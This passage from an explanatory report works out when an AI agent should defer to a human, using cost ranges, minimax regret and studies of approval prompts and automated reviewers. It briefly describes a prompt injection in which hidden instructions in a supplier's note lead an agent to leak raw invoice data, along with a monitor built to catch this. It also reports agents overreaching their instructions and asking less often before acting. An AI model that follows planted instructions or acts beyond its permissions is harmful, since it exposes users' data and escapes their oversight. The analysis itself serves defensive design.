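GPT-5.6 Sol answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5 but refused less often when it should have, and its overall score was slightly lower. Letting models reason for longer had a similar effect. These scores don't separate the skill of recognising a question with no answer from that of withholding a doubtful answer because an error would have serious consequences.

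A test of prompts on four models comes closer to measuring that second skill. A simple hint that refusing is allowed improved UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13 for every model. An instruction to first consider each question's risk worked better than the hint for DeepSeek V4 Flash but worse for the other three, and it barely helped two of them. Since the prompt gave no numerical costs, the models had to estimate both the stakes and their own confidence.

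In every comparison, ranking replies by the model's stated confidence gave a better score than using its decision to answer or refuse. The stated confidence therefore contained information about the model's reliability that its decisions had not used, and an external rule could use it.

### What to do with a range of costs

Every study above gave the model one exact target or set of payoffs at a time, so there is no evidence that a model responds sensibly to a statement like "an error costs between $100 and $10,000." An owner with such a range should choose a threshold by one of the earlier criteria, such as minimax regret, and apply it in code. The prompt can then be limited to what prompting does well, offering deferral as an explicit option and asking for a confidence score. If the owner later narrows the range, she can update the threshold without testing whether the model responds to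 the change.

If the model itself has to decide when to defer, she can test whether it responds to the stated error cost. She runs the same cases with the lowest and then the highest error cost in the prompt, keeping the deferral cost fixed. At the highest error cost, the model should defer more cases overall, including every case it deferred at the lowest. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because the model could still defer the wrong cases or switch between acting and deferring at the wrong probability.

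A model that fails the test may still be useful. It follows roughly one fixed policy, and the owner can use its error and deferral rates to calculate that policy's expected loss at each end of her range. She can use the same calculation to choose between separately trained models. Suppose the loss from an error is between 1 and 20 times the value of a right answer, and the choice is among the three mathematics models above. The worst-case regret is 0.45 points per question for the model trained at a penalty of 1 and 0.21 for the model trained at 10, so minimax regret favours the more cautious model.

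Separate models make sense when the owner has a few well-defined levels of cost and can afford to train a model for each. She can also combine the models in code. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever a model abstained. The full sequence got 90% right and 10% wrong. Leaving out the last model, which never abstains, lowered the errors to 6.9% and the right answers to 88.5%. The owner can switch between these two setups without retraining, and neither requires a model to respond correctly to a stated penalty.

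## How wide can the cost ranges be before the rule stops helping an AI agent?

Ordinary code can apply a threshold for any cost ranges an owner supplies, but wider ranges settle fewer cases. With the database agent's ranges, $100 to $10,000 for a wrong deletion and $2 to $10 for a check, every error probability between 0.02% and 10% is contested. As before, this agent's figures follow from the definitions.

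### The contested zone in powers of ten

The contested zone runs from r1 = d1/C2 to r2 = d2/C1. Dividing the second by the first gives (C2/C1) × (d2/d1), so the width of the zone in powers of ten is

log10(C2/C1) + log10(d2/d1).

For the database agent this is 2 + 0.7 = 2.7. The formula assumes that the two costs vary independently and that r2 is at most 100%. If records with costlier errors also cost more to check, the zone is narrower.

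The share of cases inside the zone depends on the agent's error probabilities. Suppose they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across the five powers of ten from 0.001% to 100%, so that as many cases lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 1% and 10%. The agent should clearly act on the 26% of cases below 0.02% and clearly defer the 20% above 10%, and the other 54% are contested. If the owner makes the error-cost range ten times narrower, the contested share falls to 34%. Raising the lowest error cost to $1,000 does this by increasing the cases to defer from 20% to 40%, while cutting the highest to $1,000 does it by increasing the cases to act on from 26% to 46%.

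### Is the rule better than deferring everything?

An owner who finds all this too uncertain can have the agent defer every case, which requires no estimates of costs or probabilities. The rule is worth using only if it does better than that.

Suppose again that one unknown pair of costs applies to every case, with error probabilities uniform between 0 and some maximum m. The regret per case is then C(t − r)²/(2m) for a threshold t and a true cost ratio r. Deferring everything means setting t to 0, and its regret is largest when errors are cheap and checks are expensive, at C1 × r2²/(2m). The minimax-regret threshold has equal regret at the two extreme pairs of costs. Dividing its worst regret by that of deferring everything gives

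((1 − r1/r2) / (1 + √(C1/C2)))².

The formula holds when r2 is at most m. For the database agent, with m at 10%, it gives (0.998/1.1)², or 0.82, so the best threshold has a worst regret of $4.12, which is 18% less than the $5.00 for deferring everything. When the range of error costs is wide, the saving is roughly 2√(C1/C2), so a range a hundred times wider cuts the saving to about a tenth.

The last column of the table repeats the comparison for error probabilities spread evenly on the logarithmic scale.

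| Error cost | Width of contested zone | Saving, probabilities uniform from 0 to 10% | Saving, probabilities spread on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 exactly | 0.7 | 84% | 98% |
| $100 to $1,000 | 1.7 | 45% | 88% |
| $100 to $10,000 | 2.7 | 18% | 70% |
| $100 to $100,000 | 3.7 | 6% | 48% |
| $100 to $1,000,000 | 4.7 | 2% | 25% |

The two columns differ because the agent has many more very safe cases under the second assumption. Only 0.2% of the uniform cases have an error probability below 0.02%, compared with 26% of the cases on the logarithmic scale. An agent whose work is mostly routine can therefore benefit from the rule even when its owner's cost estimates span four powers of ten. If few cases are very safe, a span of two powers of ten removes most of the benefit.

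In the uniform case, narrowing the range of error costs from either end raises the saving from 18% to 45%, but the amount of money involved and how much the agent does depend on which end is narrowed.

| Error cost | Worst regret of deferring everything | Worst regret of the best threshold | Share of cases the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to $10,000 | $5.00 | $4.12 | 9% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.50 | $0.28 | 3% |
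| $100 to $1,000 | $5.00 | $2.77 | 26% |

Raising the lowest error cost rules out the case where needless checks waste the most money, and cutting the highest lets the agent do more of the work. Learning the exact price of a check would lower the worst regret, to $1.46 if the price were $6, but would raise the saving over deferring everything only from 18% to 19%. An owner deciding whether to use the rule at all should therefore investigate error costs first.

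### A test on IT support tickets

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested the reject rule on 47,837 support tickets, each belonging to one of eight queues. Its illustrative costs are 0 for a correct automatic routing, 1 for sending the ticket to a person and 5 for a wrong routing. At these costs, the system should route a ticket automatically when it is at least 80% confident.

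For a simple word-based classifier, the best threshold on separate calibration data was 0.60. On test data, that threshold cost 0.472 per ticket, compared with 0.556 at 0.80, 0.763 for routing everything and 1 for deferring everything. The costs and the rule behind the 0.80 threshold were correct, but the classifier was underconfident, so 0.80 was the wrong cutoff for its scores. Gupta's published figures imply that the classifier chose the right queue for about 88% of tickets with a stated confidence between 0.60 and 0.80, which is above the break-even point, and for about 73% of those between 0.50 and 0.60, which is below it.

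Gupta then varied both costs. Each cell in the table gives the confidence threshold chosen on calibration data, the cost per ticket on test data and, in brackets, the saving compared with routing every ticket or deferring every ticket, whichever is cheaper.

| Cost of a human check | Wrong routing costs 2 | Wrong routing costs 5 | Wrong routing costs 10 | Wrong routing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
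| 0.5 | 0.55: 0.220 (28%) | 0.71: 0.293 (41%) | 0.79: 0.342 (32%) | 0.88: 0.374 (25%) |
| 1 | 0.39: 0.298 (2%) | 0.65: 0.482 (37%) | 0.71: 0.586 (41%) | 0.79: 0.684 (32%) |
| 1.5 | 0.22: 0.306 (−0.2%) | 0.53: 0.606 (21%) | 0.65: 0.789 (47%) | 0.79: 0.934 (38%) |
| 2 | route all: 0.305 (0%) | 0.42: 0.698 (9%) | 0.65: 0.963 (37%) | 0.71: 1.173 (41%) |

The threshold beat both simple policies in 14 of the 16 settings. At the original costs, this analysis chose 0.65 instead of 0.60 because it searched thresholds in finer steps, and the test result was slightly worse.

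Each cell assumes that the owner knows the costs. If she knew only that they lay somewhere in the grid, she would have to pick one threshold for all of it. Gupta's figures can be used to calculate the worst regret for the five thresholds published in detail. A threshold of 0.60 has the smallest, about 0.48 per ticket, compared with 1.70 for deferring everything and 2.7 for routing everything. The cost of an error varies tenfold across the grid and the cost of a check fourfold, so the contested zone is 1.6 powers of ten wide. The 0.60 threshold reduces worst regret by 72% compared with deferring everything. This is more than the 45% or so given by the formula for uniform probabilities, because this classifier had many safe tickets.

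The rule did almost nothing for the language models in the study. Better cost estimates cannot help a system that cannot tell which of its cases are safe. Gupta prompted four small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without examples. The best was right on 48% of tickets. After recalibration, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt deferred every ticket at the 80% threshold, and the eighth routed 19 of 1,000 tickets. With examples, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 100%.

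### What a check costs, and how often agents ask

Recent studies give some idea of what a human check costs. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who approved or denied all 18 actions of a simulated assistant took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured a median of 16 seconds for a bare approval prompt and 39 seconds for one with a full log of the agent's earlier steps. If a person's time costs $1 a minute, these checks cost between 13 and 64 cents. Gupta cites much higher industry averages for IT support tickets, $17.19 for one handled by phone and $37.52 for one handled in person. The ticket figures cover the whole ticket, while the approval figures leave out the cost of interrupting someone.

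How often agents ask for approval depends mostly on the permission system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user, taking over three hours at 16 seconds each. Having a second AI agent review those requests reduced the interruptions to 3. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that under a similar system, about 7% of chats with the coding tool Cursor have at least one interruption, while some business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked. Both sets of figures come from companies describing their own products, and OpenAI warns that its ratios depend on the setting.

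A cheap check is not worth much if the person misses the error. Suppose the person catches a share h of the agent's errors. Deferring then costs d plus the expected loss from the errors that slip through, (1 − h)eC. Setting this equal to eC gives a threshold of

d/(hC).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers rejected the one clearly dangerous command that appeared among a coding agent's ordinary requests. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people rejected 45% of unsafe actions with the bare prompt and 76% when the interface stated the combined effect of the agent's steps.

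| Share of errors the person catches | Threshold if a check costs $5 and an error $500 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 76% | 1.3% |
| 45% | 2.2% |
| 13.6% | 7.4% |

If an owner doesn't know where in this range her staff fall, her contested zone is about 0.75 powers of ten wider than the costs alone suggest. The formula ignores good actions that the person wrongly rejects. The lowest figure may also be too pessimistic for people working on their own projects. The testers had nothing at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for the automated reviewer that it sells. But users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests they read few of them carefully.

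Better evidence can be worth the extra time. With time at $1 a minute, the interface that stated the combined effect costs 28 cents more per check than the bare prompt and raises the share of errors caught by 31 percentage points. The benefit exceeds the added cost when the expected loss from an action, eC, is above about 90 cents. That threshold is imprecise because the catch rates come from groups of only 20 volunteers, and only half of their cases were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues also could not rule out that the new interface does no better than the full log.

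### When each deferral makes the next one more expensive

The database owner treats the cost of checking a case as fixed, though unknown. But if one employee does all the checking, that cost depends on how many cases the agent sends.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a system in which a language model's doubtful answers join a queue for an expert. In their experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight cases. They prove that the best policy defers when the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which is the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes for the cases behind it. Without the waiting cost, the threshold would be an error probability of 25%. With it, no single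 threshold is always right, because the threshold rises as the queue grows. In the final round, their formulas give 31% with an empty queue, 56% with three cases waiting and 91% with seven.

An owner who knows only the average cost of a check will defer too much. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $500, error probabilities are uniform from 0 to 10%, and a check costs $2 when the employee is idle, rising linearly to $10 if the agent defers every case. If the agent defers a share q of its cases, each check costs 2 + 8q dollars, so checking costs an average of 2q + 8q² dollars per case. One more deferral adds 2 + 16q dollars, because it also slows the other checks. Setting that equal to the expected error cost gives a threshold of 2.7%, with 73% of cases deferred. Using the average cost of a check instead gives a threshold of 1.7%, with 83% of cases deferred, and costs 33 cents more per case. Part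 of the apparent uncertainty about the deferral cost is therefore under the owner's control, because the choice of threshold affects how much each check costs.

People also become less careful as they review more actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a check costs $5 and an error costs $500, that decline raises the error probability at which a check is worth its cost from 5.9% to 20%. An owner who responds to uncertainty by sending everything to a person may therefore be paying for checks that catch few errors.

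When the model defers, the expert's answer shows whether the model was right, a benefit the simple rule leaves out. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system gets no feedback on the answers it releases without review. If it relies on its average accuracy so far, a few lucky early answers can make a group of cases look safe. It then stops deferring those cases, so it gets no feedback that could correct the mistake. Their algorithm instead uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it defers more at first and less as the expert's answers accumulate.

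### Errors that build up over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. At an error probability of 0.12% per step, the chance of at least one error is 5.8% over 50 steps and 45% over 500. This growing chance does not by itself change the threshold. If each error does separate damage, the expected losses add up, and the agent should still compare eC with d at each step.

The threshold changes when later steps build on earlier ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an error costs $10 to fix plus $10 for every later step that depended on it, and asking for a check costs $1. If every step depends on all the earlier ones, an error costs $200 at the first step and $10 at the last. The agent should therefore ask when the chance of error is above 0.5% at the first step, but only when it is above 10% at the last.

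Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent later asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file looks ordinary, so the error probability for that step seems low. They built a monitor that tracks which data each file came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations in their tests, and blocking the actions it flagged reduced one agent's unsafe effects from 43% to 5%. An estimate of e has to cover the sequence of steps an action completes as well as the action itself.

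One check on a whole plan can replace many checks on individual steps. If an error costs $500, a $5 check covering 20 steps is worthwhile when the average error probability per step exceeds 0.05%, compared with 1% for a check on a single step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems that already do this, such as the coding agent Devin, which asks for approval of its plan and again for the finished code. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may just need changing more often. Reviewers may also miss more in a longer review. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, Hossain and colleagues' participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions both with the log and with the new interface.

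People tend to check less as tasks get more complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Separate ranges for each type of action

A cost range is often wide because it covers different kinds of actions. Suppose the database agent edits fields, deletes records that a backup can restore, and deletes records permanently. A check still costs $2 to $10. The case-by-case minimax-regret formula, (d1 + d2)/(C1 + C2), gives the thresholds.

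| Action | Error cost | Contested zone | Ask when the error probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a field | $1 to $10 | 20% and above | never |
| Delete with a backup | $20 to $100 | 2% to 50% | 10% |
| Delete permanently | $1,000 to $10,000 | 0.02% to 1% | 0.11% |
| One range for all three | $1 to $10,000 | 0.02% and above | 0.12% |

With one range for all three, the agent would ask about an edit that has a 1% chance of being wrong, spending at least $2 to avoid an expected loss of at most 10 cents. Separate ranges give almost the same protection against permanent deletions and remove most of the other checks.

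The group of actions where errors do the most harm may be small. In a sample of about a million actions by agents that use Anthropic's models, only 0.8% seemed irreversible. One of Anthropic's own models classified the actions, and some of them may have been simulated.

Some products already sort actions this way, though without explicit costs. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, agents can edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job or writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agents' own permissions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by reversibility and impact. It warns that overly coarse categories block safe actions and overly fine ones are a burden to maintain.

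Sorting can also go wrong. Yan had a language model assign software tools to categories such as spending money or deleting something. When a rule banned a category, it missed 14% of the tools that belonged there. If the database agent's software misclassified a permanent deletion as an edit, the agent would never ask about it.

People may also avoid making the decision. Yan asked one group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action before the simulated day, and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond their instructions than people who approved every action individually, mostly because they approved those actions when asked. Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random. The rules also contained no error probabilities, so the result is not evidence against setting a threshold for each type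 of action. It suggests that an owner should work out a numerical threshold instead of defaulting to "ask".

Models are unreliable at doing this sorting themselves. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one feature, such as whether a file was moved to the trash or permanently deleted. Making an action irreversible reduced how often a model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These effects are approximate because some pairs also differed in other ways. All ten models asked less often when they carried out the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

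### When the owner cannot name a highest cost

The highest error cost appears in the denominator of every threshold based on worst-case cost, worst-case ratio or minimax regret. If that cost has no upper limit, all of these thresholds fall to zero, and the agent should defer whenever it has any chance of being wrong.

In practice this happens long before the cost is infinite, because the database owner cannot verify very small error probabilities from an error-free log. Even after 10,000 deletions with no errors, the owner cannot show that any group is safe enough for the case-by-case threshold once a deletion could cost more than about $40,000.

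A prior can keep the threshold above zero if very expensive errors are rare enough. Suppose every error costs at least $100, and the chance that it costs more than x dollars is (100/x)². The average cost is $200, so with an average check of $6 the threshold is 3%. If the chance is 100/x instead, one error in a hundred costs more than $10,000 and one in ten thousand costs more than $1 million. The average is then infinite and the threshold is zero again. Capping the loss makes a large difference to minimax regret and a smaller one to expected cost:

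| Most an error can cost | Threshold under minimax regret | Threshold under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.0012% | 0.59% |
| $1 billion | 0.0000012% | 0.35% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% |

An owner who trusts this prior can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about the cap, but few owners have enough data to distinguish 100/x from (100/x)² at amounts they have never lost.

Deferring everything does not solve the problem either, because people miss errors. If a person catches 76% of errors and an error with a 0.1% probability would cost $10 million, sending the case to that person still leaves an expected loss of $2,400. The owner then has to remove the option or limit the damage. The automatic reviewer for Anthropic's coding agent should never approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside the company. For the database agent, if staff can restore a backup within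 30 days, a deletion is no longer permanent and costs $20 to $100, and the threshold rises from 0.11% to 10%.
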